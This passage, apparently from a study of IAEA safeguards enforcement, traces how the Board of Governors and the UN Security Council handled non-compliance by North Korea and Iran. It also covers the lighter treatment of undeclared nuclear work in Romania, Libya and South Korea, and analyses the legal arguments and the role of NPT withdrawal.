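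On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance by 28 votes to two. China and Libya voted against, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained. The finding came 51 days after the request for a special inspection and less than eleven months after the initial report. The Board also found, under the article that corresponds to paragraph 19 of the model agreement, that the agency could not verify that there had been no diversion. It reported both findings to the Security Council, the UN General Assembly and all IAEA members, and told North Korea to grant the access Blix had requested.

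### What the Security Council asked for

Blix told the Council on 6 April that when a state resists the agency's rights, safeguards need "the backing of the Security Council" to remain credible. Two days later the Council's president said in a statement that the members were "concerned" and encouraged the agency to keep consulting.

The divided Council took another month to agree on resolution 825, which it adopted on 11 May. The Council "called upon" North Korea to comply with its agreement as the Board had specified on 25 February, which included opening the two sites. It "requested" Blix to go on consulting and to report "in due time", and "urged" other governments to encourage a positive response. Findlay attributes the mild language to China, which opposed demanding a return to compliance. The resolution set no deadline or penalty. The Council had not acted under Chapter VII of the UN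 Charter, so North Korea was under no new legal obligation.

The inspectors got less access after the report than before it. The UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), which contains Blix's account of these months, describes a visit in May at which inspectors could only maintain the agency's monitoring equipment. In August another team waited for delayed visas, carried out part of its inspection and left. North Korea agreed to talks in Pyongyang that September but wanted them to deal mainly with the agency's "injustice", and they achieved nothing. In December Blix told the Board that the work North Korea allowed no longer gave any meaningful assurance even about the declared facilities.

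The IAEA's General Conference and the UN General Assembly were much less divided than the Security Council. Both called for North Korea's immediate cooperation, the General Conference by 72 votes to two and the General Assembly by 140 to one, with only North Korea against. Neither vote could compel North Korea to cooperate.

### The refuelling and the Agreed Framework

The inspectors had one other way to check North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea claimed that the 5-megawatt reactor still held its first load of fuel. If so, the reactor could not have supplied a large quantity of used fuel for secret reprocessing. The inspectors wanted to examine the fuel as it came out to see whether its history fitted the claim. In May 1994 North Korea removed the fuel hastily, in a way that made the examination impossible.

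On 10 June the Board concluded that North Korea was "continuing to widen its non-compliance" and reported it to the Council again. This time it also suspended all technical assistance except medical projects, one of the agency's own penalties. Three days later North Korea left the IAEA. The agency maintained that North Korea's safeguards agreement was still binding, since the duties came from the NPT and not from IAEA membership. North Korea claimed a "special position" in which it no longer had to let inspectors do their work under the agreement.

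Former US president Jimmy Carter travelled to North Korea that month and helped to calm the crisis. Negotiations then led to the Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994 between North Korea and the United States. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its existing reactors and related plants, and the United States would arrange for it to receive fuel oil and new power reactors less suited to making weapons material. Under the deal, IAEA inspectors stayed at Yongbyon continuously for eight years to monitor the freeze. The Board's finding and resolution 825 had not achieved such a presence.

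But it did not open the two suspected waste sites, although the Board had called access to them urgent in 1993. North Korea did not have to return to full compliance with its safeguards agreement until the key nuclear components of the new reactors were due to be delivered, which by 2002 was expected in mid-2005. Mohamed ElBaradei, who later succeeded Blix, thought that this left North Korea in "an automatic state of noncompliance", with the approval of the governments that had complained about it. According to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*, 17 rounds of technical talks made no progress on the main issues. In September 2000 the agency estimated that it would need three to four years to verify the initial report, but North Korea would not discuss its plan for doing so.

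### Expulsion, withdrawal and a nuclear test

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme, and the oil deliveries stopped soon afterwards. On 12 December North Korea said it was ending the freeze. On 22 December it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out.

On 6 January 2003 the Board warned that North Korea would be in further non-compliance unless it cooperated. On 10 January North Korea announced that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. On 11 June 1993, one day before its original notice of withdrawal would have expired, it had "suspended" the withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary. By its reckoning, the suspension had only paused the notice period, so one day remained. The NPT's members have never issued an agreed statement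 on whether the withdrawal was valid, and the IAEA, which is not a party to the treaty, says that it cannot decide the question.

On 12 February the Board declared that the safeguards agreement was still binding, found North Korea in further non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council again. In April the Council expressed "concern", as it had in 1993.

North Korea tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006, and within five days the Council adopted resolution 1718, which banned trade in arms and luxury goods, froze assets, and restricted the travel of people involved in the nuclear programme. Goldschmidt points out that this was the Council's first legally binding action on the case, thirteen years after the first report. He blames the delay mainly on China, which feared that harsh sanctions would bring down the government in Pyongyang, send refugees across the border and unite Korea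 under an ally of the United States. He considers the sanctions too mild and too late.

The Security Council imposed the sanctions because of the nuclear test. It had not imposed any when North Korea refused inspections, ended the freeze, expelled the inspectors and left the treaty. Inspectors returned in July 2007 under another political agreement and left again in April 2009. In September 2022 the agency reported that it had had no access to any location in North Korea since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace. It never obtained the samples it had sought from the two sites.

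### Special inspections in practice

A special inspection is the strongest means of access in an ordinary safeguards agreement, and the agency has rarely used it. Laura Rockwood, a former IAEA lawyer, recalled for Findlay that there had been three before 1991, all at declared sites. In 1992 Romania's new government invited one to expose what its predecessor had done. ElBaradei was apparently reluctant to call it a special inspection, because he thought of those as something the agency demanded, not something a state requested. The agency later met a similar refusal in Syria but did not ask for a special inspection there.

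North Korea's case shows why a special inspection is a poor way to get into a building that a state wants to keep closed. The agreement gives inspectors no means of entering by force, and the state knows in advance exactly which places interest them. But a formal request can help the agency establish a breach. Through the autumn of 1992, North Korea could keep the question open with further talks, because Blix had only an unanswered request for a visit. The request of 9 February was a specific demand with a legal basis, which the Board could endorse and set a deadline for. When North Korea refused, the Board could cite a breach, even though it did not know what was under the building.

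### Whether refusal is enough

The agency accused North Korea of failing to cooperate and denying access, not of making a bomb or diverting plutonium. Carlson gives the legal reasoning for treating refusal as sufficient for a finding of non-compliance. A state must carry out its agreements in good faith, and the purpose of a safeguards agreement is verification, so a state that blocks verification commits a material breach whether or not it is hiding anything. Carlson gives two examples, refusing to facilitate a special inspection and ignoring a call from the Board for "essential and urgent" action, and North Korea had done both.

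If refusal is a breach in itself, a state gains no legal advantage by hiding evidence of diversion. Carlson says that to find diversion, the Board would need enough evidence to think it more likely than not. A state can prevent such a finding by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

North Korea relied mainly on sovereignty and military secrecy, but it also had an argument from the text of its agreement. Article 77 allowed the agency extra access "in agreement with" North Korea, and it is hard to see how a state breaks a rule by withholding consent that the rule requires. But the same article sent urgent cases to Article 18, and the Board had declared this one urgent. Article 18 let the Board "call upon" North Korea to act, without explicitly requiring North Korea to obey. That duty has to come from Article 3, which required both sides to cooperate and which Blix listed first among the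 breaches. The reading is sound, because the Board's power to demand urgent action would be worthless if a state could lawfully ignore it. A drafter could still avoid the argument by writing the duty to obey into the access clause itself.

The agreement also protected North Korea by promising it "every reasonable opportunity" to reassure the Board before any report, and it had several. The agency held talks in Vienna and Pyongyang before Blix made his formal request. The Board then allowed a month, and after North Korea announced its withdrawal, the Board waited almost three weeks before making its finding. North Korea complained that Blix had taken the discrepancies to other governments before finishing his consultations with it, but by then the two sides had been discussing them since the previous summer.

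Paragraph 76(d) of the model agreement also protects states in unusual circumstances. A state with good reason to limit access temporarily must promptly make arrangements with the agency that still let it do its job. Carlson's example is a major safety problem at a site, and as of 2022 no state had ever invoked the paragraph. A military emergency might conceivably qualify. But the paragraph only allows a state to change how or when inspectors see a place, and North Korea would not discuss the inspection at all. It also ignored Blix's offer to shield military equipment from view, the kind of compromise the paragraph envisages. Carlson distinguishes a justified limit from a refusal by whether the state makes a good-faith effort to satisfy the agency in some other way.

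The precedent is narrower than Carlson's general statement suggests. The Board already had the sample results and satellite pictures when it called the access urgent. Blix told the Council that a state could not keep inspectors out by calling a site military where there was "prima facie evidence" of its relevance to safeguards. The case therefore supports treating refusal as sufficient for a finding of non-compliance once the agency has shown a reason to look. It does not settle what happens if a state refuses a request for which the agency has little or no evidence.

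### Withdrawal as an answer

Article X of the NPT allows a state to withdraw if it judges that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the Security Council and explain its reasons. Its safeguards agreement lapses when it leaves, so a state that faces a penalty for refusing inspectors can give notice and, three months later, no longer have to admit them.

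Leaving the treaty does not erase a breach the state has committed, and the notice period gives others some time to respond. The Board used that time well in 1993, finding North Korea in non-compliance 20 days after the notice. The Security Council took most of the remaining time and adopted resolution 825 about a month before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

Withdrawal has more effect on the penalties. Withholding the agency's benefits puts pressure only on a state that still wants them, and North Korea responded to the loss of technical assistance by giving up its membership. But sanctions under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind a state whether or not it is in the NPT, so they are the only formal penalty that remains for a state willing to leave.

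The possibility of withdrawal can also weaken the response of governments that would rather keep a state in the treaty than punish it. Resolution 825 asked North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal as well as to comply, and keeping it in the NPT became one of the aims of the negotiations with the United States. Announcing that it would leave gave North Korea something to bargain with.

Goldschmidt (2007), in *Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime*, proposed that the Council decide in advance what happens when a state withdraws from the NPT after being found in non-compliance. A general resolution under Chapter VII would declare such a withdrawal a threat to international peace and require the state to surrender, under IAEA supervision, the nuclear material and equipment it had obtained while in the treaty. Goldschmidt answered the objection that the Council is not a legislature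 by arguing that amending the NPT was hopeless and that his rule would affect only states already found in breach. He also addressed the objection that the permanent members would never give up their vetoes, replying that they would keep them over any action against a particular state.

The second answer also shows the proposal's weakness. The Council discussed North Korea in 1993 and 2003, but its members did not agree on sanctions, and a duty to meet would not have produced that agreement. By 2018 Goldschmidt had added to his proposal that the five permanent members would declare that none of them intended to veto sanctions on a withdrawing state if it was the only one opposed. The declaration would not be legally binding, and two permanent members acting together could still block the Council.

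Goldschmidt's other remedy is a safeguards agreement for each individual facility, which does not lapse when a state leaves the NPT. He wants suppliers to insist on one before they transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology. North Korea already had such an agreement from 1977, covering a research reactor and one other research facility. It was suspended only while the comprehensive agreement of 1992 was in force, so even on North Korea's view of its withdrawal, the older duties should have revived in 2003. But they did not cover the 5-megawatt reactor or the reprocessing plant. North Korea had built both in its domestic programme, so no foreign supplier was in a position to require an agreement for them.

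## Iran, 2002–2015: a finding held back, then reported

The Board of Governors had a detailed account of Iran's breaches in November 2003, but it made no finding of non-compliance until September 2005 and did not report Iran to the Security Council until February 2006. The evidence of those breaches hardly changed in between, but the state of Iran's talks with three European governments did. Those governments were willing to hold the report back as long as Iran kept its side of a bargain.

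### The undeclared uranium

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group told a press conference in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak. Several governments had been telling the IAEA about suspected secret work since the early 1990s, but according to Findlay the agency could act this time because the allegations were specific and public. In September ElBaradei, by then Director General, raised them with Gholam Reza Aghazadeh, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, who agreed to an October visit. After what ElBaradei called "a long list of excuses", the visit took place in February 2003. Iran then acknowledged that it was building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz and, at Arak, a plant to make heavy water, which some reactors need.

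Building the plants in secret was not clearly a breach. Iran argued that the technical arrangements attached to its safeguards agreement required it to tell the agency about a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material entered it. The agency had later asked states to give notice as soon as they planned a plant. Every other state with such arrangements had accepted this, but Iran did not do so until 2003.

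The clear breaches concerned nuclear material that Iran had imported, processed and used without reporting it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), ElBaradei's report of 10 November, describes how Iran retracted parts of its account as inspectors checked it. Iran had imported uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, in 1991. When 1.9 kilograms of it was found to be missing, Iranian officials said it had evaporated through leaking valves. Iran also denied having tested centrifuges with nuclear material at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran. In August 2003 inspectors took samples there that contained particles of highly enriched uranium. In October Iran admitted it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the workshop.

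Iran made other admissions in the same way. It had recorded some depleted uranium as lost in processing, and admitted using it in experiments only after the agency found traces of the product in waste. In a letter of 21 October it disclosed a laser enrichment programme that had run from 1991 to 2000. It had also separated a small amount of plutonium between 1988 and 1992. Iran said that the highly enriched particles came from contaminated centrifuge parts it had bought abroad.

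Iran replied that the violations were trivial and that decades of sanctions had forced it to hide some of its work (PBS, 2003). The amounts were small, but enrichment and plutonium separation are the two ways to make material for a bomb.

### "Breach" instead of "non-compliance"

The United States had wanted a finding of non-compliance since June 2003, when ElBaradei sent the Board his first written report. American officials pressed him to use the word "non-compliance", expecting that the Board would then have to report Iran to the Security Council. He declined and said the agency's work was unfinished. In September the Board called it "essential and urgent" that Iran correct its failures by the end of October, and asked ElBaradei for a report that would allow it to draw "definitive conclusions". John Bolton, the State Department official in charge of arms control, took that phrase to mean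 a report to the Council. According to Findlay, nobody in Vienna seems to have read it that way.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom wanted to negotiate, and on 21 October their foreign ministers went to Tehran. Iran agreed there to cooperate fully, sign an Additional Protocol and voluntarily suspend enrichment and reprocessing. In return, the ministers said that if Iran did so, the Board should be able to resolve the immediate situation. Goldschmidt, who then ran the agency's safeguards department, writes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* that people understood this to mean the three would not seek a report to the Council in November. On 10 November, the day ElBaradei issued his report, Iran told him that it accepted the protocol and was suspending enrichment. Goldschmidt considers this the main reason the Board held back.

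ElBaradei wrote that Iran's concealment had led to "breaches of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement. He also wrote that there was "no evidence" to date linking the undeclared work to a weapons programme. Findlay thinks that ElBaradei, a lawyer, meant "proof", and calls the sentence unnecessary. The sentence infuriated Washington, and the American governor told the Board that the agency was "dismissing important facts" from its own investigation.

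ElBaradei had taken legal advice about the word "non-compliance". The question had not come up before because, according to the former agency lawyer Laura Rockwood, the Board had broadly agreed on Iraq, Romania and North Korea that a breach had occurred and that the Council should be told. The Board was divided on Iran. After examining the Statute, the safeguards agreements and the earlier cases, the legal office concluded that the Director General could decide whether and when to report non-compliance to the Board, and whether to use that term. It also concluded that "non-compliance", "breach" and "failure to comply" meant the same thing.

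The second conclusion is convincing, since a state that breaches an obligation to comply is not complying. The first is harder to reconcile with Article XII.C, under which the Director General "shall" pass on the inspectors' report. But in this case ElBaradei did send the Board the facts and left out only the label of non-compliance.

If the words meant the same thing, ElBaradei must have chosen between them for their effect. He said that he did not want to prejudge the Board's decision. People sympathetic to him told Findlay that he wanted to leave time for diplomacy. ElBaradei had failed to prevent the invasion of Iraq that March, and he feared that Iran would leave the NPT, as North Korea had just done. Australia and others objected that he had let politics influence a technical judgement. Findlay answers that the agency's staff stayed out of politics by describing the facts and leaving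 the verdict to the Board. This fits the Statute, which refers to breaches the Board "finds to have occurred", but it works only if the Board is willing to reach its own verdict.

The Board repeated ElBaradei's words in its resolution of 26 November 2003. It said that it "strongly deplores" Iran's "past failures and breaches" but made no finding of non-compliance. It said it would meet immediately to consider "all options at its disposal" if further serious failures came to light. The UK Foreign Office (2003) had just told the Board that Iran had admitted giving incomplete or incorrect information on essentially every part of its fuel-cycle work that the agency had probed. Britain did not dispute the breaches but did not want to act on them yet. Findlay (2016) notes that the Secretariat never used the word "non-compliance" about Iran, or in the later cases of Libya, South Korea, Egypt and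 Syria.

### Two years of deferral

Further failures came to light in February 2004, when ElBaradei reported that Iran had left out details of its centrifuge research. Among the Board's Western members, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States wanted a strongly worded response, while the three European states wanted a mild one. Both the United States and Iran privately asked ElBaradei to help with the drafting, and the Board adopted a text by consensus. In June the Board deplored Iran's lack of full cooperation. Iran responded by again making and testing centrifuges, and the Tehran agreement collapsed.

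In September 2004 the Board said it would decide in November whether to take further steps. Just before the November meeting, Iran signed the Paris Agreement with three European governments. Iran would again suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing work, which the agreement defined carefully, if the three governments did not support a report to the Security Council. The Board welcomed the agreement and again made no finding of non-compliance. In the first half of 2005 it received only oral briefings.

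Iran's cooperation therefore benefited both Iran and the inspectors. From late 2003 Iran acted as if the Additional Protocol were in force, although it never ratified the protocol. Findlay credits the wider access this gave inspectors with revealing new information. Early in 2005 Iran also allowed a highly restricted visit to Parchin, a military base where the agency suspected work on weapons, but refused a follow-up.

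The arrangement ended after Mahmoud Ahmadinejad won Iran's presidential election in June 2005. In August Iran broke the agency's seals and resumed uranium conversion, the step that produces the gas for enrichment. The Board urged Iran to reverse this, but Iran did not.

### September 2005: the finding without the report

At the September meeting the Europeans proposed reporting Iran to the Council. China and Russia objected that the agency could resolve the matter itself, and the Europeans rewrote their draft. On 24 September the Board adopted the revised draft by 22 votes to one (Venezuela), with 12 abstentions. According to leaks of the confidential vote, the abstainers included China, Russia, Brazil, Pakistan and South Africa, and India voted in favour.

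In IAEA (2005), the Board found that Iran's "many failures and breaches" constituted non-compliance "in the context of Article XII.C". It also found that Iran's history of concealment and the resulting lack of confidence in its programme raised questions "within the competence of the Security Council", the wording of Article III.B.4. Either finding was enough to bring the case to the Council.

But that day the Board neither reported Iran nor notified the Council. It said only that it would address "the timing and content of the report required under Article XII.C", along with the notification. It thus acknowledged the duty to report but postponed the report. Since the Statute sets no deadline, the postponement was probably lawful.

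The first finding cited ElBaradei's report of November 2003 for the details of the breaches, so the Board was now declaring non-compliance over conduct it had declined to call non-compliance 22 months earlier. Iran had since corrected much of it, and the Board itself recalled ElBaradei's remark that "good progress" had been made. Peter Jenkins, then Britain's governor, later thought that more states would probably have voted in favour if Iran had not made those corrections.

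The Board's requests to Iran went well beyond the safeguards agreement. It urged Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol, suspend enrichment and reconsider building a heavy-water reactor. It also asked for access to individuals, purchasing records and certain military workshops, and said that some of these measures would "extend beyond the formal requirements" of Iran's agreements. The Board meant to use the unsent report to persuade Iran to do things that the Board had no power to order.

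### February 2006: the report

In November the Board delayed the report again because Russia had offered to enrich uranium for Iran in a joint venture on Russian soil. The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) describes both delays as attempts to give Iran "yet another opportunity" to choose diplomacy. Iran rejected Russia's offer, and in January 2006 it began removing agency seals from centrifuge equipment at Natanz and other sites.

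At a special meeting on 4 February, the Board voted 27 to three, with five abstentions, to have ElBaradei report to the Council. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against (IAEA, 2006). China, Russia, Brazil, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had reportedly abstained in September, now voted in favour.

The resolution did not openly follow either route in the Statute. Findlay points out that it neither repeated the word "non-compliance" nor cited the relevant article. It asked ElBaradei to tell the Council what steps the Board required of Iran, and to pass on all the agency's reports and resolutions on the case. He did so the same day, according to the United Nations' *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General* (2006). He was to report to the Board again in March and then send that report to the Council. Findlay sees an advantage in this awkward formula, because it kept the initiative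 with the Board, which had the technical expertise.

The Board reported Iran to the Security Council 27 months after ElBaradei described the breaches, and it did so because Iran had resumed enrichment work, which did not breach the safeguards agreement. Iran was entitled to enrich uranium under safeguards, and the Board itself had described the suspension as voluntary and not legally binding. The report was still valid because the earlier breaches were real, but Iran could now claim that the Board was punishing it for using a legal right.

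### The access Iran took back

Before the vote, Iran had told ElBaradei that it had been implementing the Additional Protocol voluntarily. It ended that cooperation the day after the vote. Iran Watch's *Ahmadinejad* (2006) reproduces the president's order, and Dawn's *Tehran asks IAEA to remove cameras* quotes the letter to the agency, in which Iran limited its commitment to "the NPT Safeguards Agreement". From 6 February, inspectors lost the wider, short-notice access they had used for more than two years.

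Iran had offered this access mainly to avoid being reported to the Security Council. ElBaradei recalled that the Iranians believed their cooperation would prevent a report. Once the Board had reported them, they had no reason to continue the access. Because Iran had never ratified the protocol, the agency could not call the withdrawal of access a breach.

Ordinary inspections continued, and Iran stayed in the NPT and the IAEA. By 2015 only Japan was receiving more inspections. This is the main difference from North Korea, where the report led to the agency losing most of its access to declared sites as well. Inspectors in Iran could still measure the declared uranium at Natanz, but they could say much less about what might be happening elsewhere.

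In March 2007 Iran also went back to the old rule of giving 180 days' notice of new plants. In September 2009 it disclosed a second enrichment plant, at Fordow near Qom, which it had been building without telling the agency.

### What the Council made binding

The Council first responded with a presidential statement on 29 March 2006. On 31 July it adopted resolution 1696, which ordered Iran to suspend enrichment and reprocessing within a month or face possible sanctions. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* counts six resolutions in all. All but the fifth changed Iran's legal position.

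| Resolution | Vote | What it added to the safeguards agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 1696, July 2006 | 14–1 | Iran must suspend all enrichment-related and reprocessing work, including research |
| 1737, December 2006 | 15–0 | Iran must also suspend heavy-water projects and give the IAEA the access it requests to settle open questions; states must stop supplying sensitive nuclear and missile goods and freeze listed assets |
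| 1747, March 2007 | 15–0 | Iran may not export arms; more asset freezes |
| 1803, March 2008 | 14–0, one abstention | Travel bans on listed people; wider limits on goods with both civilian and military uses |
| 1835, September 2008 | 15–0 | Nothing new; the Council repeated its demands |
| 1929, June 2010 | 12–2, one abstention | Iran may not build new enrichment plants or work on missiles able to carry nuclear weapons; states may not sell it heavy weapons; Iran must give early notice of new plants |

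Resolution 1696 turned a suspension that the Board had called voluntary into a legal duty. Resolution 1737 went furthest on access. Iran could hold up a special inspection under its safeguards agreement by withholding consent, but Resolution 1737 required it to provide whatever access the agency requested to verify the suspension and resolve the open questions. Resolution 1929 specified that this meant access without delay to sites, equipment, people and documents. The Council called on Iran to ratify the Additional Protocol but never ordered Iran to apply it.

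Iran rejected the demands and went on enriching uranium. In early 2012 the agency asked to visit a building at Parchin where it suspected Iran had tested high explosives. Resolution 1929, which was binding and had been in force for a year and a half, gave the agency a stronger legal claim than the safeguards agreement did, but Iran still refused. Agency officials did not enter the building until September 2015, after a political deal.

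### Objections to the Board's competence

Iran said that the February 2006 decision had no legal basis because the inspectors had never concluded that there was non-compliance. This argument relies on the first step of Article XII.C, in which inspectors report non-compliance before the Board acts. Goldschmidt replies that it is irrelevant whether the inspectors used the word "non-compliance". The Board reported Libya to the Council in 2004 based on a report that also used only the word "breach", and nobody claimed the Statute forbade it. Goldschmidt had led the investigation of Iran, so he was defending his own work, but his reply is sound. If Iran were right, the Director General could block any finding by using a different word. Goldschmidt regretted that the agency's legal office had never officially rebutted Iran's claim, which allowed it to spread.

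The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) complained that the Board had voted without consensus and under pressure from certain powers. There was pressure, but the Statute requires a majority, not consensus.

Michael Spies of the Lawyers' Committee on Nuclear Policy, an American disarmament group, made a more careful objection. *Iran and The Limits of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Spies, 2007) accepted that inspectors had documented eighteen years of violations but argued that these did not meet the criteria that the Statute and Iran's safeguards agreement set for a report. The agreement gives this view some support, because Paragraph 19 ties a report to the agency's inability to verify that there has been no diversion, and inspectors had accounted for the material Iran had declared.

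But the Board relied on Article XII.C, not paragraph 19. Article XII.C requires it to report a breach that it finds "to have occurred", even if the state has since corrected it, though the correction may be a good reason for leniency. Paragraph 19 would not have helped Iran much either, because it also applies to hidden material, which the Board noted the agency could not yet rule out.

Spies's argument about intent was stronger. In 2005 an American diplomat listed signs that a state means to build a weapon, among them enrichment without a clear economic purpose, secret facilities and deception. Spies answered that a state might do such things for prestige or for naval reactors. The Board did not need to settle this. In its resolution it said it was "uncertain of Iran's motives" and based the finding on what Iran had failed to report.

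The same problem affected the agency's inquiry into weapons research, such as tests with high explosives or designs for a missile warhead, which may involve no nuclear material. Iran argued that the IAEA's mandate covered only nuclear material. Findlay counters that the agency had examined weapons work in Iraq and South Africa, and that no other international body could do it. These arguments do not quite establish legal authority, however, and ElBaradei had told the Board that the agency's power to pursue such matters was "limited". Iran's argument had some merit until December 2006, when the Council ordered Iran to help resolve all outstanding issues.

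Iran also objected to the agency's standard of proof. From 2006 to 2011 the agency's reports regularly concluded that inspectors could verify the declared material but could not give "credible assurance" that nothing was undeclared. Iran called this wording unusual and asked for the formula used for other states. Amano, who succeeded ElBaradei in 2009, answered that no standard formula existed. Christopher Ford, a former American official, defended the agency in a 2012 exchange with the law professor Daniel Joyner and the verification specialist Andreas Persbo. *Iran, Nonproliferation, and the IAEA* (Ford 2012) distinguishes Iran's safeguards obligations from its further, voluntary promises, both of which the agency was checking. The distinction matters for judging Iran's complaints because breaking a voluntary promise may justify suspicion but is not non-compliance.

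### Objections to the Council's demands

Iran's main argument against the sanctions resolutions was that Article IV of the NPT recognises an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and that the Council could not forbid what the treaty allows. The usual reply is that, under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under other treaties. The Council had already used this power in 1991, when it banned nearly all of Iraq's nuclear activities, including peaceful ones. The suspension it demanded of Iran was also meant to last only until Iran had restored confidence.

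Iran also argued that the Council had never determined its programme to be a threat to the peace, a step required before the Council can act under Chapter VII. The resolutions contain no explicit determination. Their defenders reply that invoking the articles on enforcement, as the Council did, implies one. The wording could have been clearer, but no court routinely reviews the Council's decisions, and governments treated the sanctions as binding.

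Even if the Board had made a legal mistake, the resolutions would probably still have been valid. The Security Council does not need a correct IAEA report to act, because it can take up a threat to the peace on its own initiative, as it did with Iraq.

### The 2015 deal and the closed file

In November 2011 Amano published a 14-page annex on possible military dimensions of Iran's programme, but the agency made little progress on the issue over the next four years. On 14 July 2015 Iran reached a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear work, some lasting 10 to 15 years, and agreed to apply the Additional Protocol again in exchange for sanctions relief, though the UN sanctions returned in 2025. The deal allowed Iran to keep enriching uranium, which the Council had been ordering it to stop since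 2006.

On the same day Amano and Iran signed a "road-map" for settling the questions about weapons research by the end of the year. Amano delivered his final assessment on 2 December. As Findlay summarises it, the agency had found no sign of forbidden activities after 2009 and no diversion of material. It judged some of Iran's civilian explanations for its research implausible and could not verify what had happened at Parchin. The assessment did not use the word "non-compliance" or even "breach". A Director General normally indicates in such reports that the agency will keep checking unresolved points, and Findlay found it most unusual that Amano did not.

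On 15 December the Board closed its consideration of the matter, as Iran had long demanded. It noted that Iran and the agency had carried out every step in the road-map on schedule, but did not declare that the questions had been answered. The governments that had negotiated the deal wanted it to take effect, and an open inquiry into the past was an obstacle. Findlay reads the decision as not excusing Iran's past conduct. The Board indicated that the agency would follow the case for as long as the deal lasted, and asked Amano to report every quarter and whenever he had reasonable grounds for concern. A few years later the agency was again asking Iran about its past work, this time because of uranium traces at places Iran had never declared.

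## Breaches treated lightly: Romania, Libya, South Korea and Egypt

While the Board of Governors was putting off a decision on Iran, it dealt with undeclared nuclear work in Libya, South Korea and Egypt. It found Libya in non-compliance within three months, reusing a formula from a small 1992 case in Romania, but made no finding against South Korea or Egypt. None of the four states was penalized.

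### Romania, 1992

In 1985, under Nicolae Ceaușescu, scientists at the Pitești research institute secretly separated about 100 milligrams of plutonium from used reactor fuel. They worked in a shielded room, using a small quantity of fuel that Romania had asked the IAEA to exempt from safeguards. In April 1992, after Ceaușescu's fall, staff reorganising the institute found two vessels of the resulting solution. According to Blix's letter of 2 July to the UN Secretary-General, who passed it to the Security Council, the new authorities reported the discovery on 29 April and asked for a special inspection. Inspectors confirmed their account in early May.

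The amount was one ten-thousandth of the kilogram of plutonium that a state may ask the agency to exempt. Blix still told the Board in June that Article XII.C required him to report "any non-compliance". He said the safeguards system could not be expected to detect such small quantities, but that states still had to observe their agreements scrupulously. The Board's chairman then noted the non-compliance of "the former regime", thanked the new government for coming forward and said the Board was satisfied with the corrections. He asked Blix to report it to the Security Council and the General Assembly "for information purposes". The Board adopted no resolution, and Findlay found that the agency gave the case almost no publicity.

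### Libya, 2003–2004

On 19 December 2003 Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, announced that his country would give up its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. American and British officials had negotiated this with Libya for months, and their specialists had visited more than ten sites without telling the IAEA. The next day a Libyan delegation told ElBaradei that Libya had been trying to develop uranium enrichment for more than a decade and had obtained documents on designing and building a nuclear weapon. Much of this had come through a smuggling network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan. Libya had also acquired uranium in secret, including two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride.

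The United States and Britain planned to fly the sensitive equipment out of Libya themselves. ElBaradei warned the British ambassador that he would tell the Board the two governments were interfering with his duties. In January 2004 they agreed that the agency would take its measurements and samples before the equipment left.

ElBaradei reported on 20 February that Libya had been "in breach of its obligation to comply" with its safeguards agreement, almost the same words he had used about Iran three months earlier. According to UN News' *UN nuclear watchdog report chief hails Libyan cooperation* (2004), he also called the country "very forthcoming" and thought others should follow its example.

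ElBaradei had avoided the word "non-compliance" in Libya's case, but on 10 March the Board found, under Article XII.C, that Libya's past failures "constituted non-compliance". In the same sentence of its resolution, the Board commended Libya and asked ElBaradei to report the matter "for information purposes only". Annan (2004) passed the resolution on to the Security Council in *Letter dated 11 March 2004 from the Secretary-General*. In April the Council's president welcomed Libya's decision to disarm.

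Findlay suggests two reasons for the formula. After the invasion of Iraq a year earlier, Libya wanted reassurance that no Council member would use the report to justify military action. Other governments hoped that gentle treatment of Libya would encourage Iran to cooperate. The formula has no legal force, since the Board cannot tell the Council what to do with a report. But the Council's five permanent members all sat on the Board, so they must at least have gone along with it.

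Goldschmidt's *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* lists several gains for Libya in the years that followed: the end of some American sanctions in April 2004, talks with France on nuclear cooperation, and a seat on the Security Council in 2008. In September 2008 the Board returned Libya to routine safeguards, although the agency still did not know where the two tonnes of uranium hexafluoride had come from.

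### South Korea, 2004

On 23 August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium in 2000. They had used lasers to separate uranium-235 from vaporised metal. According to ElBaradei's report of 11 November, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (IAEA, 2004), the scientists started with 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium and produced only 200 milligrams of enriched material, but its enrichment averaged about 10 per cent and peaked at 77 per cent. The starting metal came from about 154 kilograms that South Korean laboratories had made in the 1980s without telling the agency.

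Inspectors also looked into an older plutonium experiment. In 1981 scientists in Seoul irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium in a research reactor, which created about 0.7 grams of plutonium. The next year they dissolved the uranium to study how to separate out the plutonium. South Korea later reported the irradiated uranium to the agency as discarded, unirradiated material.

South Korea disclosed its laser work itself, but it had spent years denying or avoiding questions. Inspectors had found traces of plutonium in 1997 and raised them in 1999, but South Korea did not admit to the plutonium experiment until March 2004. The agency asked to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and again in April 2003. South Korea refused both times and said the laser programme used no nuclear material.

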